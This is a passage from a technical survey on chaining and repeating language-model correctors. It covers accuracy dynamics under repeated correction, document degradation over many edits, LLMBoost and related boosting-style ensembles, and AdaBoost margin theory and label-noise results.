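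The comparison with ordinary voting matches the number of chains but not the amount of computation. Eight chains, each with one first attempt and four rounds of three steps, require 104 model calls, compared with eight for the ordinary vote. A vote among about a hundred fresh answers would have been a fairer comparison. It might not have done much better, though, because Bilal and colleagues found that fresh answers soon become repetitive. On AIME 2024, going from two samples to 32 raised the number of distinct lines of reasoning only from about 1.2 to 2.5. More rounds of correction did not always improve accuracy. With eight chains, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% on AMC after two rounds, 35.0% after three, 42.5% after four and 40.0% after five.

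Voting adds up the outputs of several chains, as boosting adds up its learners, but it doesn't train any chain on the errors that remain. Chains from the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. A program can count the votes only if it can match the answers, as it can with numbers. Two good replies to an upset user will almost never be identical, so voting on free text requires a judge to group or rank the replies.

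### How averages mislead

Liu and colleagues found large differences between problems, whereas the two-state model treats all questions as equally difficult. After many rounds, accuracy on their nine hard problems ranged from 0% to 80%. Accuracy on some problems settled within a few rounds, while on another it was still improving after 80 rounds.

Average accuracy can hide a corrector's effect when easy and hard questions are mixed. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a damage rate of 0.02 and a repair rate of 0.38, which gives a limit of 95%. The other half are hard, with a damage rate of 0.30 and a repair rate of 0.10, which gives a limit of 25%. The upstream model gets 70% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right, for an average of 60%. After one pass, accuracy is 80% on the easy questions and 40% on the hard ones, so the average is still 60%. With more passes, accuracy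 rises toward 95% on the easy questions and falls toward 25% on the hard ones, but the average stays at 60%. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the corrector does nothing. Applying it repeatedly to only the easy questions would raise the average toward 72.5%.

A mixture also makes forecasts too optimistic. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 answers are bad and that the corrector never damages a good one. Each pass repairs half of the remaining bad answers to 200 of the questions, but the other 200 bad answers can never be repaired. The first pass repairs 100 of the 400 bad answers, so the two-state model with a = 0 and b = 0.25 predicts that accuracy will approach 100%. But the second pass repairs only 50 of the remaining 300 and the third only 25 of 250, so the repair rate seems to fall although the corrector hasn't changed, and accuracy never exceeds 80%.

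This problem could still exist even though Yang and colleagues found agreement between different starting points. If every question has its own limit, the average converges to the average of those limits wherever it starts. To detect the problem, developers need to estimate the rates separately for different kinds of question. This can be difficult. Wang and colleagues tried to predict a and b for each question, but the predictions were so unstable that they went back to averages over whole datasets. Their skip rule therefore compares an estimate for one question with a limit for the average question.

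### Memory and changing rates

The model also assumes that the next result depends only on whether the current answer is right or wrong. Yang and colleagues showed the language model only its latest answer, which removes any direct influence from earlier rounds. In an ordinary chat, earlier answers and criticisms stay in the context and may influence the next revision. Even without them, some wrong answers may be much easier to fix than others. A solution with one arithmetic slip is probably easier to fix than one that misunderstands the problem.

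The effect of repeating a corrector also depends on how it chooses tokens. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) followed texts through 50 rewrites. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, most chains soon stopped changing or began cycling through a few close paraphrases. Random sampling delayed this repetition. If a corrector with greedy decoding copies a bad answer once, it will get the same input on the next pass and copy it again, so the repair rate for that answer is zero on every later pass, however high the average was on the first.

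Two experiments on code security give different impressions of how the rates change. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) had five code models review and revise their programs three times. The average share of secure programs rose from 70.74% to 79.43%, with most of the gain in the first one or two rounds. New vulnerabilities became slightly more common in the last round, at around 1–2%. Constant rates of fixing and introducing vulnerabilities would produce about the same slowdown, since the two-state curve also flattens as it nears its limit.

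*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) is harder to reconcile with constant rates. Over ten rounds of changes, later rounds introduced vulnerabilities at a higher rate than early ones. The code also became more complex, which tended to go with more vulnerabilities. Even when the prompt asked for better security, models often fixed obvious problems while adding new ones. Similarly, *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) found that security degraded at a rate of 28.6% with GPT-4o despite explicit instructions to strengthen it. If each pass makes the material harder to handle, a rises with t, and accuracy can go up at first and then down. The two-state model with constant rates between 0 and 1 cannot produce this rise and fall when a + b is below 1.

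### Rewriting text with no single right answer

Alignment often concerns qualities that vary by degree, such as tone, length and caution. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied how repeated rewriting affects such qualities. They passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites, with five chains for each combination of text, model and task. The six models included GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B. The tasks were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. After every step, they measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

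They then fitted a straight line that predicts each property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating this step leads to the limit I/(1 − s), called an attractor. The two-state formula has the same form, with b in place of I and 1 − a − b in place of s. Suppose I is 100 words and s is 0.5 for length. The attractor is then 200 words, and one step would expand a 100-word text to 150 words and shorten a 400-word text to 300.

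Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Toxicity had a stronger attractor than the other properties and quickly fell to nearly zero. Attractors were weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing a text, so looser instructions made the starting text matter less. The attractor's position depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B tended to lengthen them.

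The result of one rewrite did not reliably predict the result of many. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. This suggests testing alignment correctors over the whole chain, not just one pass. It also suggests that a repeated corrector shifts answers towards the length and tone it tends to produce, even when the answers were already fine. Applying these results to correctors is an inference, because Perez and colleagues asked the models to transform texts, not to improve them.

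Repeated passes through a model can change facts as well as style. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate news articles into another language and back many times, which gradually distorted the content. More restrictive prompts and a lower temperature (less randomness in choosing tokens) reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. This fits Perez and colleagues' finding that higher temperatures strengthened the attractor's pull in a rephrasing task.

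### Damage to documents and code over many edits

Stronger and more recent models still lose information when they edit the same document many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this loss with edits that can be undone. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then in a new session merges them back into one file sorted by date. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. Ten such round trips make 20 edits. A program written for each type of document compares the final version with the original, so the score does not depend on a language model's judgment.

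One study tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including recipes, music notation and crystallography. After 20 edits, the average score was 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 71.5% for GPT-5.4, so these three models lost about a quarter of the content on average. Across all 19 models, the average loss was about half. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it with essentially no loss.

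In the two-state model, the repair rate b is close to zero here, because the language model no longer has access to the original and usually can't restore a number that an earlier edit changed. If b = 0 and there is any damage, the limit is zero. Scores kept falling when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, and GPT-5.4 dropped below 60%. But the decline slowed more than a constant damage rate would predict. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after the first round trip, and losing the same share each time would have left 56% after ten, but it scored 71.5%. One possible reason is that the most fragile parts are damaged first, which would be another effect of unequal difficulty.

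Most of the damage behind the smooth average came from rare, large failures rather than many small ones. Each of these failures lowered the score by at least ten points in a single round trip. About 55% of GPT-5.4's runs had at least one within 20 edits, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A few clean passes on a test set are therefore weak evidence of the risk in a longer chain. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly changed it, which is probably harder for a reader to notice.

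Corrections to a chat answer should be safer than these edits because the corrector sees the user's question every time, which may help it restore lost content, and because chat answers are short. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 retained 91.4% of documents with about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% of those with about 10,000. Newer models may also do better, since scores rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Tools for reading and writing files and running code did not help, at least in the basic setup that Laban and colleagues used, where GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower with them, at 68.3%.

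Repeated changes to code can also reduce its quality without destroying its content. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 coding agents build programs in stages by extending their own earlier code. The code became more repetitive or wordy in 75.5% of the runs, and in 77% its complexity became more concentrated in a few overgrown functions. Human-written code in 473 comparison projects also deteriorated over time, but less often and by less. Prompts that asked for clean code reduced the initial wordiness by up to about a third, but the code then deteriorated just as fast. Some growth in complexity was unavoidable because the agents were adding features rather than correcting mistakes.

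## How quickly do gains shrink as new correctors are added?

Applying the same corrector repeatedly stops helping once it worsens as many answers as it improves. Training a new corrector for each step should work better, because each new one can learn from the errors that remain. Few experiments have done this with more than two language models, and in those, the first added model brought most of the gain.

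The clearest measurements come from *LLMBOOST* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, December 2025), which chained up to four copies of the same language model, trained each one to correct the one before, and measured accuracy at each chain length.

### How LLMBoost works

Chen and colleagues call their procedure chain training:

1. Fine-tune the first model in the ordinary way, on questions with known answers.
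2. Run it on the training questions. Keep its hidden states (the numbers passing between its layers) and note every token where its top choice was wrong.
3. Fine-tune the second model on the same questions, with the first model's hidden states as extra input and a loss that penalises it for favouring the first model's mistakes.
4. Treat the second model as the new predecessor and repeat.

In LLMBoost, the new model adds its predecessor's hidden states to its own at every second layer. It therefore has access to the predecessor's intermediate computation as well as its answer, so LLMBoost is more than a chain of output corrections. This also requires the models to have matching designs and vocabularies.

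The error-suppression loss applies wherever the predecessor's top choice, w, differs from the right token, y. It equals

−log σ(β[log p(y) − log p(w)]),

where p is the new model's probability, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β is 0.1. The total loss adds 0.9 times the usual −log p(y) on every token. If the new model gives the right token 0.6 and the old mistake 0.2, the suppression term is 0.64. If it reverses the two, the term rises only to 0.75, while the usual term rises from 0.46 to 1.45. Suppression is thus a gentle push on top of ordinary fine-tuning.

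When generating text, LLMBoost adds a fraction λ of each later model's logits to the first model's, but only for the later model's two highest-scoring tokens. Suppose the first model gives "41" a logit of 10.5 and "42" a logit of 10, and the second gives them 9 and 12. With λ = 0.3, the totals are 13.2 for "41" and 13.6 for "42", so the answer changes from "41" to "42".

Each new model learns from the mistakes of its immediate predecessor, whereas in gradient boosting it would learn from the errors that remain after all the earlier models are combined. A third model may therefore learn to avoid a mistake that the first two combined no longer make.

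Chen and colleagues also removed the components one at a time, using two Qwen2.5-7B models and two sets of simple math word problems, MAWPS and SVAMP. One model alone averaged 89.1% accuracy, and the full pair averaged 91.5%. The pair reached 90.3% without the suppression loss and 89.9% without the shared hidden states. Removing the hidden states eliminated about two thirds of the gain, so correctors that only add logits would probably gain much less.

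### Accuracy with one to four models

The main test covers four arithmetic datasets: MAWPS, SVAMP, the harder GSM8K, and AQuA, which contains algebra problems. The table shows average accuracy in percent and the net share of the remaining errors that each new model removed.

| Models in the chain | Llama-3.1-8B | Errors removed by the newest model | Qwen2.5-7B | Errors removed by the newest model |
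|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2 | – | 77.5 | – |
| 2 | 71.5 | 10% | 80.2 | 12% |
| 3 | 72.4 | 3% | 80.6 | 2% |
| 4 | 72.4 | 0% | 80.7 | 1% |

If every new Llama model had removed 10% of the remaining errors, as the second one did, four models would have reached about 77%.

Chen and colleagues describe the improvement from one to four models as a "monotonic trend", while acknowledging diminishing returns. The averages are monotonic if a tie counts, but the scores on individual tasks are not. Adding the fourth Llama model lowered the AQuA score from 47.6% to 47.1% and the SVAMP score from 81.3% to 80.9%, and adding the fourth Qwen model lowered the GSM8K score from 78.9% to 78.7%. Some scores had already fallen when the third model was added. For example, the Qwen chain's MAWPS score fell from 94.1% to 93.2%.

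The gains sometimes last longer. On six commonsense datasets, the second Qwen2.5-7B model raised the average from 82.3% to 85.6%, and the third raised it to 86.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the third model added only 0.1 points on the same datasets.

Voting is a useful comparison because it combines several models without any correction. On arithmetic, a vote among three Llama models scored 69.7%, compared with 72.4% for the chain. For Qwen, voting scored 79.4% and the chain scored 80.6%. Sequential correction therefore adds some accuracy beyond voting, although the Qwen chain's lead shrank from 2.2 points with two models to 1.2 with three.

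A pair of 7-billion-parameter Qwen models scored about the same as a single model with 14 billion parameters. The pair averaged 80.2% on arithmetic, compared with 80.1% for the larger model, and scored 85.6% on commonsense questions, compared with 85.1%. Within arithmetic, the larger model did better on AQuA and GSM8K, and the pair did better on the easier MAWPS and SVAMP.

The pair took 0.075 seconds per token on two processors, compared with 0.098 for the larger model. It saves time by passing hidden states layer by layer, so the second model can start before the first has finished. Adding a third Qwen model raised the arithmetic score by 0.4 points, but the time rose to 0.103 seconds per token, even with a third processor.

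### Do the later gains exceed the noise?

Chen and colleagues give no error bars, but the test sizes give a rough estimate of the sampling error. The usual test sets contain 254 problems for AQuA, 238 for MAWPS, 1,000 for SVAMP and 1,319 for GSM8K. If adding a model changes whether the answer is correct on a tenth of the problems, the standard error of the change in the four-task average is about 0.8 points. This excludes variation between training runs.

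By this measure, the second model's gains of 3.3 and 2.7 points are clearly real. The third model's gains of 0.9 and 0.4 could be chance, and the fourth model added no measurable gain. Chen and colleagues also tested two smaller base models, and the third model raised the average on both arithmetic and commonsense for all four base models, which is some further evidence that it helps. Most of these eight gains were below one point.

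Chen and colleagues tried ten values of the weight λ with two Llama models and averaged accuracy over AQuA, MAWPS and SVAMP. The average was 71.3% at λ = 0.1, 72.3% at 0.3 and 71.5% at 1.0. These results are too uneven to support their conclusion that careful tuning is critical. At λ = 0.4 the average fell to 71.4% because the AQuA score dropped from 46.8% to 43.9%, a difference of about seven problems, while the MAWPS and SVAMP scores did not change.

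Every weight improved on the single model, which averages 69.7% on these three tasks, but the sweep does not establish that 0.3 is better than its neighbours. The main results for these tasks are identical to the best row of the sweep, which suggests that Chen and colleagues chose the weight using the test problems. Picking the best of ten noisy scores tends to overstate the gain. With three models, they fixed the second model's weight at 0.3 and tried only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the third. The highest weight did best, so a higher one might have done better.

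### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues also prove that adding a model can reduce the error, under a condition on how well it fits the residual. Take one token in the vocabulary and let e be its residual, the target (1 for the right token, 0 for any other) minus its current probability. Let g be the rate at which its probability starts to change as λ rises from zero. If p(v) is the current probability of token v and z(v) is the new model's logit for it, then

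g(v) = p(v) × (z(v) − Σ p(u)z(u)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the chain gives the right token a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, and the new model gives them logits of 5 and 3. The weighted average logit is 4.2, so g is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the right token and −0.48 for the wrong one. The residuals are 0.4 and −0.4, so the correction has the right direction and about the right size. With λ = 0.3, the right token's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.73.

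This theorem, much like the one behind Transformer Copilot, assumes that g is closer to the residual, in mean square, than zero is. That is, s < r, where r is the root mean square of e and s is the root mean square of e − g, with g averaged over training runs of the new model. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives E[eg] ≥ r(r − s) > 0, so a small enough λ lowers the expected squared error, as in Transformer Copilot's proof.

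The theorem assumes that the new model's output already resembles the remaining error. Adding a little of that output will then help, but the hard part is finding such a model for every round. Neither this theorem nor Transformer Copilot's gives a reason to expect that a third or fourth corrector will meet the condition, or that its gain will be large enough to matter. Gains of 3 points, then 1, and so on, each a third of the one before, would satisfy the theorem but never total more than 4.5 points.

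The largest safe λ also depends on the token and its position in the answer. Chen and colleagues take the smallest safe value across the vocabulary, which gives one limit per position, but their system uses a single λ for every position and question. A λ that is safe everywhere might be so small that it changes almost nothing, and a larger one is not guaranteed to be safe.

The theorem and the system differ in other ways. The proof adds all of the new model's logits, but the system adds only two. The system also trains each new model on the latest model's mistakes alone, rather than on the residual of the whole chain so far, as in the proof. Finally, lower squared error doesn't always mean more right answers. For example, raising the right token's probability from 0.3 to 0.4 reduces the error, but if a wrong token still has 0.6, the model's top choice stays the same.

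### Why the gains shrink

Developers can check whether gains are shrinking only because few errors remain by calculating the share of remaining errors that each corrector removes, as in the table above. If that share stays at 10%, the gains in percentage points shrink even though the correctors are as good as ever. In LLMBoost, the share fell sharply while more than a quarter of the Llama chain's answers were still wrong, so a shortage of errors does not explain its results. Most of the remaining problems are also solvable, since the reasoning model QwQ-32B gets about 95% of GSM8K right on its first attempt, compared with 69.3% for four Llama models.

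Alternatively, errors may remain but offer no edge to a corrector of this kind. An eight-billion-parameter model may lack the knowledge or skill to recognise them, however it is trained. Developers can test this by giving most of the training weight to questions that the chain still gets wrong, training several new correctors of the same size, and measuring them on fresh questions that the chain also fails. If none makes a net gain, developers can try a larger corrector, or give the same one more information, such as reference documents or the results of running code. A gain that appears only after one of these changes indicates that the old correctors had no edge left.

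The third possibility is that a usable signal exists, but the correctors all miss it because they share the same pretraining and fine-tuning data. Developers can test for this by replacing the newest corrector with one of similar ability from a different model family, trained on the same data. If the replacement repairs errors that the original missed, the problem was that the correctors were too similar, not that the questions were too hard. Developers can also check whether two correctors that are both wrong give the same answer more often than they would if their mistakes were random, which is a third of the time with four options.

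Real models give the same wrong answer much more often than they would if their mistakes were random. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed, so switching to a different model family may help less than hoped.

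Shared errors also affect the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that language-model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. If a judge misses the same errors as the correctors, a chain could appear to have nothing left to fix when errors remain.

LLMBoost's results don't show whether gains shrink because later correctors lack an edge or because they share blind spots with earlier models. Every model in the main chains starts from the same pretrained weights, and sharing hidden states rules out correctors from another model family. Chen and colleagues also put a three-billion-parameter Llama model behind the eight-billion-parameter one. It raised arithmetic accuracy from 68.2% to 69.1% and commonsense accuracy from 80.0% to 83.7%. A second eight-billion-parameter model raised arithmetic accuracy much more, but commonsense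 accuracy only slightly more. The smaller model differs in both size and training, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations. Correctors that rewrite text have an advantage here because they can come from any model family.

### Where BoostLLM and EnsemW2S level off

BoostLLM, which classifies rows of tables with a sequence of small add-on modules, allows much longer chains because each module takes little compute to train. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues kept total training at about 30 passes through the data and varied the number of rounds it was split into. The scores are average precision, out of 100.

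| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per round | 30 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average precision | 74.6 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 79.7 | 79.5 | 77.9 |

Performance levels off at around five rounds and is lower at 30 rounds than at six. The correctors in the longer chains also had less training, so this drop does not show that adding a thirtieth corrector is harmful. More than half of the drop comes from a single car-rating dataset, where the score fell from 92.0 to 81.3. On the diabetes and income datasets, 30 rounds did better than six.

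Another experiment gave every module six passes and used hints from a larger set of decision trees. The score was 79.0 after five rounds and 79.1 after 30, so the 25 additional modules made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues suspected that the running total of logits had grown so large that later modules could not change its predictions. They multiplied the total by 0.9 before adding each new module, and the score after 30 rounds rose to 80.3.

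This could help when errors build up over many rounds. If every round pushes the logits for a new row one unit further towards the wrong class, the gap is 30 after 30 rounds, and a late correction of one or two units cannot close it. With the multiplier, the gap never exceeds 10. A chain can therefore stall because earlier correctors made the total overconfident, even when the newest correction is useful. Developers can test for this by shrinking the running total and checking whether later corrections start to matter. In a five-round chain, the same multiplier lowered the score from 79.7 to 78.1, presumably because there was little overconfidence to remove and the shrinking discarded useful information.

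Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, followed AdaBoost more closely. Their aim was to combine weak models into a better teacher for a stronger one. Each round gives more weight to the answer tokens that the latest model got wrong, samples tokens by weight and trains another model on them. When generating text, the system averages the models' probabilities using voting weights

α = log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(ε₀/(1 − ε₀)),

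where ε is the new model's weighted error and ε₀ is the error of the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. The pretrained model thus takes the place of random guessing. If ε₀ is 0.7, a model with an error of 0.5 gets a vote of 0.85, and one with an error of 0.7 gets no vote.

In at most five rounds, with the number chosen on validation data, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 54.0% to 57.0% on ARC (school science questions), from 81.3% to 85.2% on Quartz (questions about cause and effect) and from 61.7% to 64.0% on a mathematics test. A stronger student, Qwen2.5-7B, also gained two to three points on these tests when it learned from the combined models instead of a single model.

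Averaging five models with equal weights lowered the 3B model's Quartz score from 81.3% to 76.0% and its mathematics score from 61.7% to 56.3%. Later models that specialise in difficult tokens can evidently hurt the average unless the system controls their influence or stops adding models earlier.

In experiments with the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, an older model, nearly all the improvement in token accuracy on Quartz came from the first added model. Token accuracy was about 33.5% with one model, 40.6% with two, 40.9% with three and 41.0% with four. Accuracy on the actual task, choosing between two possible answers, stayed at about 51%, barely above guessing.

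Agrawal and colleagues claim that training error falls exponentially as long as each new model beats the pretrained one, but their proof does not establish this. Their bound is a product of factors that must each be below 1. Substituting their voting weight into the formula gives a factor of (1 − ε)/(1 − ε₀), which is above 1 whenever the new model's error, ε, is below the pretrained model's error, ε₀. With ε = 0.5 and ε₀ = 0.7, the factor is about 1.67, so the bound gets worse with each round. The experimental gains do not depend on the proof, but no boosting guarantee supports them.

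### Can one round replace the chain?

If most of the benefit comes from the first few correctors, training them all at once on the upstream model's errors and combining the results would save time, but boosting theory indicates that this generally takes much more computation than training them in sequence. *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting* (Karbasi and Larsen, 2024) proves that significantly reducing the number of rounds requires an exponential increase in total training work. *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2024) then gives an algorithm whose trade-off between rounds and work per round is nearly the best possible.

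The difficulty is that a one-round method must prepare for many possible patterns of mistakes before it has observed any of them.

These theorems concern the worst case, so they do not show that any particular set of language models needs to train in sequence. In BoostLLM's tables, though, training five modules independently gave only about a third of the gain from training them in sequence. If a chain stops improving after two or three correctors, training them in parallel would save few rounds anyway, and a single larger model may be a more practical replacement.

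The limits apply only to training. Once trained, BoostLLM's modules can all run at the same time, because each computes its logits from the input alone. LLMBoost's models can overlap but not run fully in parallel, because each depends on its predecessor's hidden states. A corrector that rewrites text can't start until the previous version is finished.

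## Do later correctors learn random errors in the training data?

A late corrector trains on whatever the chain still seems to get wrong, but some of these apparent errors don't reflect a real weakness. A correct output may have been marked wrong, the reference correction may be bad, or the upstream model may have sampled an unusually poor output. Boosting research gives mixed evidence on how much this matters. AdaBoost can keep improving on new data long after it fits clean training data perfectly, but with enough wrong labels it can do worse than a single decision tree.

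### Why more rounds can help after a perfect fit

In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) ran AdaBoost with decision trees on a standard letter-recognition task. A single tree got 13.8% of the test examples wrong. After five rounds, the trees' combined vote made no mistakes on the training data and had a test error of 8.4%. The test error kept falling with more rounds, reaching 3.1% after 1,000, when the trees had more than two million nodes in total.

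Freund and Schapire's earlier analysis had predicted that boosting for many rounds would eventually overfit, because their bound on the gap between training and test error grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

The explanation that Schapire and colleagues proposed is that the training error only counts mistakes and ignores how close each vote was. Divide the voting weights by their sum, so that the vote becomes f(x) = Σ α(t)h(t)(x) / Σ α(t). The margin of an example with label y is then

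margin = y × f(x),

which is the share of the vote for the right label minus the share for the wrong one. It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the vote is right. In the earlier example, where the correct label won the vote 1.4 to 0.2, the margin is (1.4 − 0.2)/1.6 = 0.75. With more than two labels, it is the share for the right label minus the share for the most popular wrong one.

On the letter task, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5 after five rounds, and none did after 100. AdaBoost gives the most weight to the examples with the lowest margins, even when the vote already classifies them correctly, so it keeps raising their margins.

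Schapire and colleagues also proved that large margins limit the test error. Suppose that the rules come from a finite set H and that the n training examples are a random sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every weighted vote satisfies, for a given margin θ,

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + c√(ln n × ln|H| / (θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n),

where |H| is the number of rules in H and c is a constant. So the test error is low if most margins are large, the training set is big and the rules are simple. The number of rounds does not appear.

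To see why, suppose we draw N rules at random, with replacement, each with probability equal to its share of the vote, and give them equal votes. An example with a margin above θ in the full vote then has at most an exp(−θ²N/8) chance of having a margin of θ/2 or less in the small vote. With θ = 0.5 and N = 150, that chance is under 1%. A clear vote among a million rules is therefore nearly the same as a vote among 150, and 150 simple rules can overfit only to a limited extent. The bound explains the shape of the curve, but Schapire and colleagues warn that it is too loose for numerical predictions.

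### Larger margins with worse results

In 1999, the statistician Leo Breiman designed an algorithm called arc-gv to test this explanation. It is AdaBoost with a different voting weight,

α(t) = ½ ln((1 + g)/(1 − g)) − ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

where g is twice the new rule's edge and ρ is the smallest margin on any training example so far. The first term is AdaBoost's usual weight. The second means that a rule gets a positive vote only if g is larger than ρ, which pushes the smallest margin towards the highest possible value. Breiman found that arc-gv produced higher margins than AdaBoost across the board, and a higher test error in almost every case.

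Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 rounds and trees of exactly 16 leaves. Each cell lists the AdaBoost figure first and the arc-gv figure second.

| Task | Test error (%) | Smallest margin | Average tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
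| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

They attribute arc-gv's margins to its more complex rules. Its trees had the same number of leaves but were deeper, so it was effectively choosing from a larger set H, and the bound gets worse as H grows. The individual arc-gv trees also had a larger gap between training and test error on all five tasks. But depth can't fully explain the result, because for the digits 1 and 7 the depths were almost the same and arc-gv still made nearly twice as many mistakes.

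Reyzin and Schapire then used decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, so that neither algorithm could pick more complex rules. AdaBoost still did slightly better than arc-gv on four of the five tasks. This time its average margins were much larger, from 0.20 to 0.36 compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for arc-gv, even though arc-gv's smallest margin was larger than AdaBoost's on three tasks. This result fits the theorem, which depends on the whole distribution of margins.

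That reply answers the objection to the theorem, but it doesn't show that margins explain everything. The whole distribution of margins can improve, with the complexity of the rules held fixed, without any improvement on test data. AdaBoost's test error also sometimes rises slightly after very many rounds.

The mathematics is now close to settled. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, proved a version of the bound for finite H that nobody can improve by more than a constant factor, except perhaps for astronomically large training sets. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, did the same for AdaBoost itself. If every rule has an edge of at least γ and AdaBoost runs for at least ln(n)/γ² rounds, every training example has a margin above γ/2, and the test error is at most a constant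 times

d ln(nγ²/d) / (nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n.

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures the rules' complexity as the largest number of examples they can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the first term is about 4.6% for γ = 0.1 and 12.9% for γ = 0.05. A weaker edge therefore requires more training data as well as more rounds. Other ways of combining rules can remove the logarithm. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) shows that a majority vote of three large-margin classifiers achieves the best possible expected error.

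These results set no upper limit on the number of rounds, but the AdaBoost bound requires the weak learner to have an edge on every weighting of the training examples, including one that puts nearly all the weight on the mislabelled ones. A weak learner can meet that condition only if its rules can fit the wrong labels too.

### What wrong labels do to AdaBoost

In *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, Dietterich (1999) randomly changed a share of the labels in nine datasets and compared AdaBoost with a single tree and with bagging. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives all trees an equal vote, so it gives no extra weight to examples that earlier trees got wrong. The table shows the number of datasets on which AdaBoost was clearly better, clearly worse, or neither.

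| Wrong labels | AdaBoost against a single tree | AdaBoost against bagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 better, 0 worse, 3 ties | 5 better, 0 worse, 4 ties |
| 5% | 3 better, 3 worse, 3 ties | 1 better, 5 worse, 3 ties |
| 10% | 2 better, 3 worse, 4 ties | 1 better, 6 worse, 2 ties |
| 20% | 3 better, 6 worse, 0 ties | 0 better, 6 worse, 3 ties |

With only 5% of the labels wrong, bagging did better than boosting, reversing the result on clean data. Bagging held up well at 20% noise, where it beat a single tree on seven datasets.

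Dietterich also tracked AdaBoost's weights on a medical dataset where 560 of the 2,800 training examples (20%) had wrong labels. The mislabelled examples' share of the total weight quickly approached 50%. This follows from the reweighting step, which always gives half the weight to the examples that the latest tree got wrong. If a tree predicts every true label correctly, it disagrees only with the wrong labels, so the mislabelled examples get half the weight and the next tree trains largely on errors in the data. Many of the later trees were barely better than guessing.

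The exponential loss makes this worse by giving mislabelled examples very large weights. An example's weight is proportional to exp(−yF(x)), where y is the recorded label (+1 or −1) and F(x) is the weighted vote before scaling. If the vote favours the true label by 3, a correctly labelled example has a weight of about 0.05 and a mislabelled one about 20, which is 400 times as much. Under the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−yF(x))), no example's weight exceeds 1, and the mislabelled example has only about 20 times the weight of the correct one. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) gives this as the reason why LogitBoost, a variant of AdaBoost with the logistic loss, copes much better with wrong labels.

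### Can a gentler loss solve the problem?

In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) studied boosters that minimise a convex loss, meaning one where each further step in the wrong direction raises the loss by at least as much as the step before. AdaBoost and LogitBoost are both examples. Long and Servedio proved that for any such loss and any rate of random label flips between 0 and 1/2, there is a dataset that the booster learns perfectly without the flips but gets half wrong with them.

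The construction needs only four examples and two rules. The rules return the numbers x₁ and x₂, whose signs give the label and whose sizes give the confidence. All four examples have the true label +1:

| Example | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| "Large margin" | 1 | 0 |
| "Puller" | γ | 5γ |
| "Penalizer" (two copies) | γ | −γ |

The first rule alone classifies every example correctly. Suppose γ = 0.05 and 10% of the labels flip at random, so that each example appears nine times with the right label for every time it appears with the wrong one. The vote that minimises the exponential loss is about 1.27x₁ + 2.01x₂. It gives the large-margin example a score of 1.27, the puller 0.57 and each of the two penalizers −0.04, so it misclassifies both penalizers.

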